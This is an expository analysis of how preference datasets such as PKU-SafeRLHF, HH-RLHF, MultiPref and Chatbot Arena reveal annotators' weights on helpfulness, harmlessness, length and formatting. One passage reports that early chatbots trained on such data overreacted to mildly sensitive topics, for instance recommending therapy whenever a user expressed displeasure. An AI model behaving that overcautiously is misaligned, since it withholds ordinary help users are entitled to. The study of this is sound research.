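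*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) started from 44,600 prompts, most of them harmful requests that language models had written. Three fairly small models answered, and the researchers paired responses that differed in content. With suggestions from GPT-4, 28 annotators checked each response for 19 categories of harm and graded any harm as minor, moderate or severe. They then judged which response in each pair was more helpful and, separately, which was more harmless. The dataset also includes overall choices on the same pairs, for which annotators had to balance helpfulness and harmlessness themselves.

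Two of its pairs illustrate agreement and conflict between the objectives. In the first, a user wants to bribe an official without leaving evidence. One response suggests using an intermediary, while the other warns that bribery is illegal and recommends a lawyer. The annotators rated the second response both more helpful and more harmless. In the other pair, a user wants to steal classified information from a government database, and both responses describe ways to do it. The annotators rated one more helpful and the other more harmless, so an overall choice between them would give some information about how the person choosing weighs helpfulness against harmlessness.

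Overall choices seem harder to agree on. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), a sibling project, annotators agreed 69.0% of the time about helpfulness and 66.5% about safety, but only 61.7% about which response was better overall. Two people who agree on which response is more helpful and which is safer can still disagree overall if they weight helpfulness and safety differently. But the overall question may also just be harder, so that people answer it less consistently, and the agreement rates don't distinguish between these explanations.

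The labels "chosen" and "rejected" also don't reliably show whether a response is safe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check the safety of responses in the two datasets. Its figures imply that both responses were unsafe in about 82% of PKU-SafeRLHF pairs and that both were safe in about 85% of HH-RLHF pairs. A "chosen" response in PKU-SafeRLHF is thus often only the less harmful of two harmful ones, and a "rejected" response in HH-RLHF may be a refusal that someone found unhelpful. Because a yes-or-no safety score would seldom differ within a pair, severity grades are much more useful.

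As in UltraFeedback, pairs like the one about bribery reveal little about the trade-off, because any positive weights favour the same response. How often people pick that response carries some information, but the PKU-SafeRLHF comparisons record only which response is better on each objective, not by how much. If we treat every difference as one unit, we can learn only the sum of the two weights from pairs where the objectives agree, and we need pairs where they conflict to find the difference between the weights.

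### Consensus, conflict and indifference

In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) counted conflicts among 21 principles instead of two objectives. They took the principles from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that used public input to write rules for a language model, rather than trying to discover them from the data. The principles include being helpful, avoiding harm, rejecting cruelty, protecting free speech and obeying the user.

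For each pair of responses, they asked OpenAI's model GPT-4o which response fitted a principle better, one principle at a time, and allowed it to answer that neither clearly did. They asked in both orders and discarded the few cases in which the order changed the answer. They did this for 2,354 pairs from the red-teaming part of HH-RLHF and 16,422 from PKU-SafeRLHF, and sorted the pairs into three classes:

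- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours a response, and none favours the other.
- **Conflict:** at least one principle favours each response.
- **Indifference:** no principle favours either response.

Only 15 to 20% of response pairs contained a conflict. For HH-RLHF, that leaves roughly 350 to 470 response pairs for comparing 210 possible pairs of principles.

The share of conflicts depends on how one measures helpfulness. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly on one of their two objectives did much worse than chance on the other. If a model trained to score helpfulness picks the more harmful response in most red-teaming pairs, then its measure of helpfulness conflicts with harmlessness in most of those pairs. GPT-4o could instead answer "neither", or count good advice against a crime as helpful, as the PKU-SafeRLHF annotators did in the bribery example. So the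 15 to 20% figure describes these principles as GPT-4o applies them, and a different measure of helpfulness could give a much higher figure.

When the principles were in consensus on one response, people still picked the other in 28.9% of cases in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary. They also calculated this rate for PKU-SafeRLHF's separate labels and for several language models they asked to choose the better response.

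| Whose choices | Opposed a consensus in HH-RLHF | Opposed a consensus in PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| People, main label | 28.9% | 14.4% |
| People, more helpful response | – | 20.0% |
| People, safer response | – | 14.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% |

"Arbitrary" is too strong a word for the human choices. A consensus can rest on one minor principle that the annotator hardly cares about, or the annotator may have noticed something that isn't on the list, such as clumsy writing. Ordinary noise would also be enough to explain the disagreement. In the additive model, someone who opposes the consensus 28.9% of the time has log-odds of 0.9 of agreeing with it, which is a moderate preference.

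The table also doesn't show that language models apply the principles better than people. As Buyl and colleagues point out, GPT-4o hardly ever opposes the consensus because its own judgments define that consensus. All the language models could decline to choose when neither response was clearly better, and the calculation leaves those pairs out. The human figure for PKU-SafeRLHF may also be lower partly because its annotators saw recommendations from GPT-4, a model related to GPT-4o, before they decided.

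### From conflicts to priorities

To measure priorities, Buyl and colleagues look only at pairs of responses on which two principles disagree. The supremacy of principle c over principle c′ is the share of those pairs in which the annotator sides with c:

S(c, c′) = (pairs in which the annotator picks the response that c favours) / (pairs in which c and c′ favour different responses)

They then give each principle a priority weight v, so that the difference between two priority weights predicts the supremacy. The predicted supremacy is σ(v_c − v_c′), where σ is the usual S-curve. The best weights maximise

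Σ f(c, c′) × [S(c, c′) log σ(v_c − v_c′) + (1 − S(c, c′)) log(1 − σ(v_c − v_c′))]

The sum runs over pairs of principles, and f(c, c′) is the share of all response pairs on which c and c′ disagree. This is the Bradley–Terry model with principles as players and disagreements as matches. Here is an example with three principles.

| Principles in conflict | Conflicts | Annotator sides with the first | Odds | Log-odds |
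|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid harm against be helpful | 100 | 80 | 4 to 1 | 1.39 |
| Be helpful against protect free speech | 50 | 30 | 1.5 to 1 | 0.41 |
| Avoid harm against protect free speech | 70 | 60 | 6 to 1 | 1.79 |

Setting the weight of free speech to 0 gives 0.41 for helpfulness and 1.79 for avoiding harm. These weights fit all three rows because 4 times 1.5 is 6. Real data seldom fit exactly, and the method then compromises, giving more influence to pairs of principles that conflict often. The method can also hide a pattern completely. If all three pairs conflicted equally often, and avoiding harm beat helpfulness, helpfulness beat free speech, and free speech beat avoiding harm, each 80% of the time, the three weights would be equal.

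In HH-RLHF, the highest priorities were rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech were among the lowest. No principle always won or always lost. Buyl and colleagues note that the low rank of helpfulness fits the purpose of this part of the dataset. The workers had to pick the more harmful response, so the priorities describe how people apply the word "harmful" and don't show that these workers care little about helpfulness or free speech.

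Buyl and colleagues trained two reward models on the HH-RLHF choices. These ranked the principles much as people did, with 14.3% and 20.5% of pairs of principles in the opposite order. For the two language models trained with those reward models, the figures were 71.2% and 43.9%, no closer to the human ranking than before training. The language models were tested by asking them to judge pairs of responses, which may not reflect how they write. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about assuming that a trained model adopts the priorities in its dataset.

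### Testing the method

The priority weights are closely related to the weights in the additive model. Suppose each principle either favours one response by one unit or favours neither. If just two principles apply and they conflict, the log-odds of choosing the response the first favours are its additive weight minus the second's. The difference in priority weights estimates this quantity, but it doesn't determine the trade-off ratio. Weights of 2 and 1 predict the same choices in these conflicts as weights of 11 and 10, although the first principle counts for twice as much as the second in one case and only 10% more in the other. Pairs on which only the first principle applies would distinguish the two cases, because the response it favours would be chosen 88.1% of the time with a weight of 2 and almost always with a weight of 11. These pairs belong to the consensus class, which the priority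 weights leave out.

A more serious problem is that other principles usually apply at the same time. In one HH-RLHF conversation, a user wants to find a rich man on a dating site and use him for his money. The worker preferred the response warning that this doesn't sound healthy or compassionate. According to GPT-4o, five principles favour that response, including avoiding harm and protecting free speech, and two favour the alternative: avoiding professional advice and avoiding a human-like identity. This single choice therefore counts as ten cases of one principle outweighing another. In one of them, protecting free speech outweighs avoiding a human-like identity, though the worker may not have considered either.

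This can reverse the apparent order of two principles. Suppose an annotator puts a weight of 2 on rejecting cruelty, 1 on being helpful and 0 on being non-threatening, and that whenever the non-threatening response is less helpful, it is also less cruel. In those cases, the annotator picks the non-threatening response with log-odds of 2 + 0 − 1 = 1, or 73.1% of the time. The method therefore ranks being non-threatening above being helpful, even though the annotator would pick the non-threatening response only 26.9% of the time if the two responses were equally cruel.

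Ordinary logistic regression on all 21 judgments at once would avoid this error if the data met the rank condition. Each judgment would enter as 1, −1 or 0, depending on which response, if either, the principle favours. If some pairs in the example set cruelty against helpfulness without involving threats, the less cruel response would win 73.1% of those too, which would show that being non-threatening adds nothing. The regression would also use the consensus pairs, so it could recover the ratios between weights.

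Neither method accounts for how much better one response is than the other. Suppose an annotator puts a weight of 2 on harmlessness and 1 on helpfulness, and in the typical conflict one response is three units more helpful and the other is one unit more harmless. The more helpful response wins 73.1% of the time, so both methods rank helpfulness above harmlessness, although a unit of harmlessness counts for twice as much. A new model that wrote responses with different strengths could reverse the ranking without any change in people's preferences.

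Errors by the judging model can make principles appear to conflict when they don't. Suppose ten principles favour the same response, and GPT-4o has an independent 2% chance of misjudging each one. It will then make at least one error in 18% of such pairs, and those pairs will be recorded as conflicts. The annotator will usually side with the other nine principles, so the principle GPT-4o misjudges most often will get too low a priority. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that judging even a single principle, such as rejecting cruelty, takes discretion, and that the results may reflect GPT-4o's views instead of people's.

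A principle that wins every conflict gets an infinite priority weight, for the same reason that weights grow without limit when an annotator is perfectly consistent. The principle may have won every conflict only because it had few of them. One that would win 80% of conflicts in the long run has a 33% chance of winning its first five.

PKU-SafeRLHF allows a more direct test, with just two objectives. A researcher could take the pairs in which people rated one response more helpful and the other more harmless, and count how often the overall choice was the more helpful response and how often the more harmless one. The severity grades would roughly measure how much more harmful one response was. Buyl and colleagues instead compared rankings of the 21 principles. The ranking from overall choices differed from the helpfulness ranking on 25.6% of pairs of principles and from the safety ranking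 on 32.1%. They infer that people put helpfulness first in their overall choices, but the difference is weak evidence because each figure has a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

### When the question changes with the prompt

The original HH-RLHF data also tie each objective to one type of prompt. Workers judged helpfulness in ordinary conversations and harmfulness in conversations where they were trying to provoke harm. Better measures of conflict can't separate the effect of the objective from the effect of the prompt type. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe this as confounding, meaning that something affects both what people see and what they choose.

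Two explanations could account for the workers' choices. In the first, their weights depend on the question. When asked about helpfulness, they put a weight of 2 on helpfulness and 0 on harmlessness, and when asked about harmfulness, they do the reverse. In the second, their weights depend on the prompt. They care only about helpfulness when a request is ordinary and only about harmlessness when it is dangerous, whatever question they are asked. The table shows how often each explanation predicts that they will rate a refusal as better than the alternative when it is one unit more harmless and one unit less helpful.

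| Objective and prompt | Found in HH-RLHF | If weights depend on the question | If weights depend on the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, ordinary request | Yes | 11.9% | 11.9% |
| Harmlessness, dangerous request | Yes | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| Helpfulness, dangerous request | No | 11.9% | 88.1% |
| Harmlessness, ordinary request | No | 88.1% | 11.9% |

The explanations differ only in the combinations that HH-RLHF doesn't contain, so more comparisons of the same kind couldn't distinguish between them. The dataset also has no worker judgments of which response was better overall. Dividing the harmlessness weight from one task by the helpfulness weight from the other wouldn't give a trade-off ratio, because each task has its own scale. The original data therefore can't show how the workers would trade one objective against the other.

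In practice, the developers set the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. Bai and colleagues report that early versions of their chatbot overreacted to even slightly sensitive topics, such as by recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. They partly corrected this by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in training. They also attribute the problem to the red-teaming task, in which workers kept picking the more harmful response. This moved the conversations towards harm and left few examples of a sophisticated response to a dangerous request, such as one that explains the problem and tries to change the user's mind. Such responses, which are both very harmless and very helpful, are needed to tell whether people like a refusal or only dislike the harmful alternative.

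Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested what happens when the missing combinations appear. They used a version of HH-RLHF in which every pair has two synthetic labels, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, added by Siththaranjan and co-authors. They drew training sets of 30,000 labelled pairs, half for each objective, and varied how often the objective matched the type of prompt. A 100% match reproduces the original pattern, while a 50% match is equivalent to assigning prompts at random.

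They trained three reward models on each set and gave each model the objective behind every label. The basic model took the objective as an extra input. The two-part model computed one summary of the text, then scored it with a separate part for each objective. The adversarial model added a penalty when the objective could be predicted from the summary, to make the model rely less on the type of prompt. The table gives their accuracy on new pairs in which the objective did not match the prompt.

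| Objective matches prompt in training | Basic model | Two-part model | Adversarial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |

When the objective always matched the prompt, all three models scored just under 55% on the unseen combinations, not much better than guessing. They scored between 64.1% and 68.4% on new matching pairs, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the failure. The more elaborate designs didn't help because the training data had no examples that separated the objective from the prompt. With 10% mismatched examples, the adversarial model gained 5.4 percentage points. Random assignment raised its accuracy on the unseen combinations to 63.7% but lowered its accuracy on matching pairs from 68.4% to 66.3%.

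Randomising the prompts let the models partly learn what each objective favours on both types of prompt. Because the added labels are synthetic, the experiment doesn't show whether real people who are asked to judge helpfulness would ignore the danger in a request. The models were also given the objective behind every label, but platforms where people write their own prompts seldom record it.

Each label compares the responses on only one objective, so even perfect scores for both objectives on every prompt would not show how anyone weighs them against each other. To learn that, researchers would have to assign both types of prompt at random and ask which response is better overall, including for pairs in which the more helpful response is also the more harmful.

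## MultiPref and Chatbot Arena: when length decides many choices

In HH-RLHF, workers knew they were judging helpfulness or harmfulness, but choices can also depend on an attribute that nobody asked annotators to judge, such as length. A strong effect of length can leave little information about the other weights. It is also hard to interpret, because long responses often contain more content.

Two public sources show how large the effect can be. MultiPref is a dataset of 10,461 comparisons on 5,323 prompts. Two crowd workers and two experts judged each comparison. Unlike most public preference datasets, MultiPref records which of its 227 annotators made each judgment. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where people enter a prompt, receive responses from two different models and vote for the one they prefer. According to Contrary Research, the site reveals the models' names only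 after the vote. In February 2026, Arena reported a total of more than five million votes. It uses the votes to rank models, and its ranking method also estimates how much voters favour longer responses.

### Length and formatting in MultiPref

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, dropped the 26% of MultiPref judgments that were ties, which left 30,847. They counted a response as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other response in its pair. One response was long in 58.7% of judgments, and it won 73% of those, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.99. This preference for length is about as strong as the preference for brevity in the first worked example, where brevity had a weight of 1.

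Formatting had almost the same effect, but responses differed in it less often. In 26.4% of judgments, only one response contained Markdown, the markup for headings, bold text and lists. The log-odds of choosing that response were 0.98, so people also chose it about 73% of the time.

Ferrara and colleagues repeated the length calculation with cut-offs of 1.25, 2 and 3. Their figures imply the following win rates.

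| Length of the longer response relative to the shorter | Share of judgments | Longer response wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 14% | 65% |
| 1.5 to 2 times | 19% | 71% |
| 2 to 3 times | 19% | 74% |
| 3 times or more | 21% | 74% |

The advantage of the longer response levels off once it is about twice as long as the other. A model with a fixed weight per hundred words would wrongly predict that very long responses nearly always win.

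The calculation includes only length, so 0.99 also reflects whatever else long responses do better. The same applies to the formatting figure. We also cannot add the two figures to predict how a long, formatted response would do against a short, plain one, because formatted responses may tend to be longer, in which case we would count some of the same wins twice.

Length and Markdown also had different effects on a model trained on the data, despite their similar log-odds. When Ferrara and colleagues trained a small language model on MultiPref with DPO, its average answer grew from 289 to 385 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the share of answers with Markdown rose by less than the uncertainty across training runs. One possible reason is that length differed in more than twice as many judgments as Markdown did.

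Length plays a much smaller part in HH-RLHF. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, report that chosen texts average 956 characters and rejected ones 940. These totals appear to include the conversation that both responses share, but the shared text doesn't affect the difference, which averages only 2.87 words. Most individual differences are also close to zero.

The workers may still have cared about length despite these figures. They could have preferred long answers in ordinary conversations and short refusals in dangerous ones, and these preferences would partly cancel in the average. Adding length to a reward model that already read the text raised its accuracy from 72% to 75%, while adding a toxicity score raised it to 78%. Length therefore seems to help predict some choices, but in most pairs the two responses differ too little in length for it to decide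 the choice.

### When one attribute always decides

An attribute is dominant if its difference decides most choices regardless of the other attributes. The table lists eight choices by a hypothetical annotator who follows a lexicographic rule, choosing by length and using accuracy only to break ties. A positive difference means that response A is longer or more accurate than response B. The last two columns show the probability of each of her choices under the additive model, with a weight of 1.10 on accuracy and a different weight on length in each column.

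| Pair | Difference in length | Difference in accuracy | Her choice | Probability if length weight is 2 | Probability if length weight is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | A | 95.7% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | A | 88.1% | 99.3% |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | A | 71.1% | 98.0% |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | A | 71.1% | 98.0% |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | A | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | A | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | A | 75.0% | 75.0% |
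| 8 | 0 | 1 | B | 25.0% | 25.0% |

Raising the length weight from 2 to 5 improves the fit for the first four pairs and doesn't affect the others, so the probability of all eight choices together rises from 4.5% to 10.0%. As the weight grows further, the probability approaches 10.5% but doesn't reach it at any finite weight. Statisticians call this "separation". Software that fits the model either reports failure or stops at a large weight that depends on its settings.

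With a perfectly consistent annotator, all the weights can grow without limit together, but here only the length weight does. The accuracy weight settles at 1.10, the natural logarithm of 3, because the more accurate response won three of the four pairs with equal lengths.

The first four pairs alone could not show whether the accuracy weight is positive, zero or negative, because the annotator would have made the same choices in each case as long as she cared more about length. Pairs 3 and 4 show that one unit of length outweighs one unit of accuracy, but not whether it would outweigh five units of accuracy.

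An attribute can also make the other attributes' weights harder to estimate without deciding every choice. If the true length weight were 5, the choice in pair 3 would be nearly certain, so it would provide only about a tenth as much information about the accuracy weight as pair 5. A researcher could still estimate both weights, but would learn about the accuracy weight mostly from pairs whose two responses are similar in length.

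MultiPref is far from this extreme. Annotators picked the shorter response in 27% of the judgments where lengths clearly differed. A choice made at that rate has a variance of 0.20, close to the maximum of 0.25, so these judgments still provide information about other attributes. In another 41.3% of judgments, about 12,700, the responses were more similar in length.

Separation can still affect individual annotators. Ferrara and colleagues note that the estimate for one person diverges if that person chose the longer response every time the lengths clearly differed. Someone who chooses the longer response 73% of the time has a 4% chance of doing so in all of ten such pairs. Separation is very unlikely for the average MultiPref annotator, who judged about 80 of these pairs, but it could happen to people who judged only a few. A mixed logit avoids the problem by combining each person's choices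 with estimates for the whole group.

### What a weight on length can mean

Even a precise estimate of the length weight doesn't explain why people choose longer responses. Some may like long answers. Others may want complete answers and take length as a sign that nothing is missing. Annotators in a hurry may pick whichever response looks more thorough, which is a form of limited attention. A developer would want to train for length in the first case, train for completeness in the second, and give annotators more time in the third.

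Additional data could help tell these explanations apart. If people like length for its own sake, length should carry the same weight when they know the responses are equally complete. If haste is the cause, the weight should shrink when annotators have more time. The usual record contains only a prompt, two responses and a choice, so it provides neither kind of evidence.

Ferrara and colleagues prove that even knowing who made each choice doesn't solve the problem. In their model, the log-odds that annotator k prefers response A to response B are

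r(A) − r(B) + θₖ[ℓ(A) − ℓ(B)]

Here r is the quality of a response, which can depend on the text in any way, ℓ is 1 for a long response and 0 otherwise, and θₖ is annotator k's bias towards length. If we add a constant to the quality of every long response and subtract it from every annotator's bias, the choice probabilities stay the same.

Suppose that length raises the log-odds of choosing a response by 0.5 for one annotator, 1 for a second and 1.5 for a third. If length adds nothing to quality, these numbers are the annotators' biases. If it adds 1, the first annotator is biased against length by 0.5, the second is unbiased and the third is biased towards length by 0.5. The choices identify the differences between the annotators' biases if enough annotators have judged the same pairs of long and short responses, but they never identify the average bias.

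Ferrara and colleagues use this model to adjust DPO. Their method learns the bias terms during training and leaves them out of the finished model. It estimated a bias of 0.69 to 0.81 towards longer responses and prevented about half of the lengthening that ordinary DPO caused. The estimate is lower than 0.99 because the trained model itself accounted for some of the longer responses' wins. The split between bias and quality also depends on where training starts and how fast each part adapts, so the estimate doesn't measure the true bias.

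They say that the data can't determine the split, so it has to be chosen. They suggest using a small set of judgments by annotators known to be unbiased, for whom θₖ is zero. That would identify the quality of long responses, but the researcher would need another way to find out who is unbiased.

### How Chatbot Arena adjusts for style

Arena's basic ranking gives each language model one Bradley–Terry score, so the log-odds that a voter prefers model A's response to model B's are β_A − β_B. This favours a model that writes long, attractively formatted answers if voters reward those features. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group that ran the site at the time, introduced a version that adds four terms:

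β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

The z terms are differences between the two responses in length and in the number of lists, headers and bold elements. LMSYS divides each difference by the total for both responses, then normalises it so that the coefficients can be compared. Before normalisation, responses of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02, while responses of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33.

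| Style terms included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

In Chatbot Arena, one extra unit of normalised length raises a response's chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to 56%. LMSYS calls length the dominant style factor, but an effect of this size doesn't make it dominant in the sense used above. The coefficient behind this figure can't be compared directly with MultiPref's 0.99, which is in a different unit and was estimated without accounting for which models wrote the responses.

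Adding length to the model reduces the coefficient for lists by nearly three quarters. This is omitted-variable bias again, since responses with more lists tend to be longer. Adding the formatting terms hardly changes the length coefficient, which suggests that little of length's effect comes from formatting.

The adjustment works only because the difference in length between two models' responses varies from one prompt to the next. If model A's responses were always one unit longer than model B's, votes between them would identify only the sum β_A − β_B + γ₁.

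In August 2024, the adjustment moved GPT-4o mini down from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The new ranking isn't necessarily the true order of quality, because the regression attributes to style the effects of everything that correlates with it, including real quality. For example, LMSYS notes that a worked explanation may make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better.

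Suppose models A and B are equally good, except that A checks its work in half of its answers. The checks make those answers one unit longer and add 1 to the log-odds that voters prefer them. Voters care only about the checks, not about length.

| A's answers | A's difference in length | A wins |
|---|---|---|
| Without checks | 0 | 50.0% |
| With checks | 1 | 73.1% |
| All | 0.5 on average | 61.6% |

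The style-adjusted regression fits these votes perfectly with a length coefficient of 1 and equal scores for the two models, so A's real advantage disappears from the ranking. But the votes would be the same if A padded half its answers and voters liked padding, and then the adjusted ranking would be correct.

Leaving a feature out has the opposite risk, because the model scores then include any bias towards it. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emoji count and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. Arena cautions that this analysis is also observational, because positive answers may also be better ones.

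Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes two more terms, added to the regression in May 2026, when the site began to count votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons. One corrects for voters' tendency in these comparisons to favour the response on the left, and the other for their tendency to favour models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier messages. Correcting for position is safer than correcting for length, because the left-hand response is no better on average if the site assigns sides at random. But a model from the same company might continue the conversation better, so correcting for company, like correcting for length, could remove some real quality.

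Style coefficients also may not carry over between tasks. In August 2025, Arena noticed that style affects votes differently when models search the web, and made the unadjusted Bradley–Terry ranking the default for search while it studied the difference. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the company publishes its ranking code and a fraction of its votes, so other researchers can check how much a ranking depends on the chosen style terms.

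### Changing one feature at a time

Researchers can edit responses so that two versions differ in only one attribute, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar propose, instead of relying on existing pairs. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made such pairs for five features: length, list structure, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness.

They used 100 questions for each feature. The questions for length, structure and jargon were real ones from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o first rewrote an answer to increase the feature, then rewrote the result to reduce it again. Annotators compared the two rewrites, rather than one rewrite and the original, so that side effects of rewriting would tend to appear in both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Most annotators were recruited through Prolific, but the researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves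 because these required expert knowledge.

People preferred the longer version only 33.7% of the time, while four reward models scored it higher 60.1% of the time. For jargon, the figures were 20.9% for people and 47.5% for the reward models. However, people favoured lists about as strongly as the reward models did.

The result for length is statistically fairly clear. Of the 89 pairs with a clear majority, the longer version won 30 (34%), with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. However, majority voting exaggerates the preference for the shorter version. If every vote had about a 39% chance of favouring the longer version, majority voting would produce this result.

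The contrast with MultiPref, where long responses won 73% of the time, fits the idea that people like what usually comes with length more than length itself. It isn't proof, since the people, prompts and instructions were different. Bharadwaj and colleagues told their annotators to justify each choice in detail and warned them that careless work would be rejected. This probably reduced the effect of haste, so annotators working quickly might still have chosen the padded version.

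Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 pairs from the dataset used to train the four reward models. When only one response contained jargon, it was preferred in 54.4% of these pairs, compared with 20.9% of the edited pairs. When only one contained a list, it was preferred in 65.5% of the training pairs. The correlation between a difference in jargon and people's choices was lower in the edited pairs than in the training data. The correlation was substantially higher for structure, and about the same for length, flattery and vagueness.

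Jargon best illustrates confounding. It may accompany expert answers in ordinary data, but people may dislike it when an edit adds the jargon without the expertise. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that the differences may also arise because a feature is more noticeable when nothing else changes. The length result is a reason not to assume that every dataset resembles MultiPref, because in this training data length had no strong positive correlation with people's choices for the edits to remove.

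The reward models relied on these features more than people did. Across the five features in the edited pairs, the average correlation was +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. So a weight fitted to a reward model's choices can't be substituted for the weight that the people whose choices trained it put on the same feature.

### What edited pairs can and cannot identify

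An edit that changes only one attribute breaks the correlation between that attribute and everything else in the text, including things nobody has thought to measure. It therefore avoids both the omitted-variable bias in MultiPref's figure and the problem with Arena's adjustment. With enough choices per pair, it identifies the effect of that edit for the people and prompts in the study.

Edits seldom change just one thing. The prompt for length told GPT-4o to make the answer longer and change nothing else, but in the paper's example, the longer version of a short sentence about exercise also adds technical words, a recommendation of 30 minutes a day and a claim about cortisol. Someone who rejects the longer version may be rejecting the jargon rather than the length. The published prompt for removing list structure is also identical to the one for removing flattery. This may be a copying error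 in the paper, but if GPT-4o did receive that prompt, some of the supposedly unstructured answers may still have contained lists.

Even a perfect edit shows the effect of only one way of changing length. Padding lengthens an answer without adding useful content, while most ordinary long answers do add some. Bharadwaj and colleagues' result suggests that people dislike padding, but it doesn't show what they would think of an extra paragraph that answered a likely follow-up question.

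To learn a trade-off from separate edits, researchers need a known unit for each attribute, and they need the same people to judge both kinds of edit. Here different groups of workers judged the different features, and the sizes of the edits have no common measure. The lower figure for jargon (20.9%, compared with 33.7% for length) therefore doesn't show that people mind jargon more than length. These pairs also can't show whether length matters more when an answer is inaccurate, because that would require editing both at once.

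Editing answers also leaves open which attributes ought to count as quality. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) train reward models on answers edited to be better or worse on attributes such as factuality. A language model lists the attributes that matter for each question, so the training relies on that list rather than learning the attributes from people's choices.

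Bharadwaj and colleagues made a similar assumption when they trained the reward models to reject edited answers. The training reduced the models' preference for padding and jargon, as intended. It also made the models choose lists about 10 percentage points less often, although their choices about lists had matched people's before the training. Like Arena's adjustment, training on edits can remove something people value if the researcher has classified it as bias.

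People may also choose a longer but worse answer because they missed an error, not because they like length. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separates these explanations for AI judges by counting a bias only when a judge first picks the right answer, then changes its choice after an edit that doesn't affect quality. Researchers could apply the same test to people, but they would have to show the two versions to different people or wait long enough for annotators to forget their first choice.

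LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting. To separate the explanations for the length effect, a trial could mix edited pairs of responses into ordinary annotation work, so that people judged them with their usual care. Some edits would add padding, and others would add the same number of words of useful content. Randomly varying the time allowed would then show how much of the preference for either addition comes from haste.

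## Community Alignment and HelpSteer2: attributes that hardly vary

Responses often differ in length, so preference data contain plenty of evidence about how much annotators care about it. They seldom differ in coherence or harmlessness, because most current models do well on both when answering ordinary questions. Annotators may care a great deal about these attributes without their choices showing it.

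A ceiling effect is a loss of information at the top of a scale. In preference data, attribute scores can cluster at the top, so the two responses in a pair nearly always tie. Choice probabilities can also cluster near 100% when one response is so much better that almost nobody picks the other.

### A thousand pairs, ten of them useful

Suppose annotators put a weight of 3 on harmlessness, and the responses in each pair are otherwise equal. A response that is one unit safer then wins 95.3% of the time. With only one attribute, the information matrix is a single number, nd²p(1 − p), where n is the number of pairs, d is the difference in harmlessness, and p is the probability that the safer response wins. The standard error of the weight is 1 divided by the square root of that number.

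| Pairs that differ in harmlessness | Size of the difference | Safer response wins | Expected choices against it | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 95.3% | 47 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 1 | 95.3% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 99.8% | 2.5 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 99.99% | 0.1 | 0.95 |

The second row could describe a dataset of 1,000 pairs with tightly clustered scores, in which 990 pairs tie on harmlessness and so provide no information about its weight. In the last two rows, every pair differs on harmlessness, but the choices are so predictable that they reveal little about the weight.

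Even the standard error of 1.5 is unreliable, because the formula assumes a large sample. There is a 62% chance that annotators choose the safer response in all ten pairs, in which case the estimate is infinite. If they choose the less safe response once, the estimate is 2.2, and if they do so twice, it is 1.4, so no possible result is close to 3.

Unlimited data would still reveal the weight in all four cases, since some pairs differ on the attribute. When most responses have similar scores, the researcher needs more varied responses, or else 100,000 pairs of the same kind to get 1,000 useful ones. The remedy for nearly certain choices is to use pairs that split annotators more evenly. For example, if helpfulness has a known weight of 1 and the less safe response is three units more helpful, annotators split evenly. A thousand such pairs would reduce the standard error from 0.15 to 0.06.

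### Why a small estimate doesn't show indifference

Software that penalises large weights can give a modest estimate even when every choice agrees. If the penalty is half the squared weight, the estimate is 2.9 with 1,000 useful pairs and the expected number of exceptions, but 1.6 with ten useful pairs and no exceptions. Ten choices are too few to offset the penalty.

Rating errors also distort the estimated weight more when real differences are rare. Suppose raters wrongly record a one-unit difference in harmlessness for ten pairs that are really tied, and annotators split evenly on those pairs. If another 1,000 pairs really differ, the estimated weight falls only from 3 to 2.9. If only ten really differ, it falls to about 1. Collecting more data with the same error rate wouldn't correct this.

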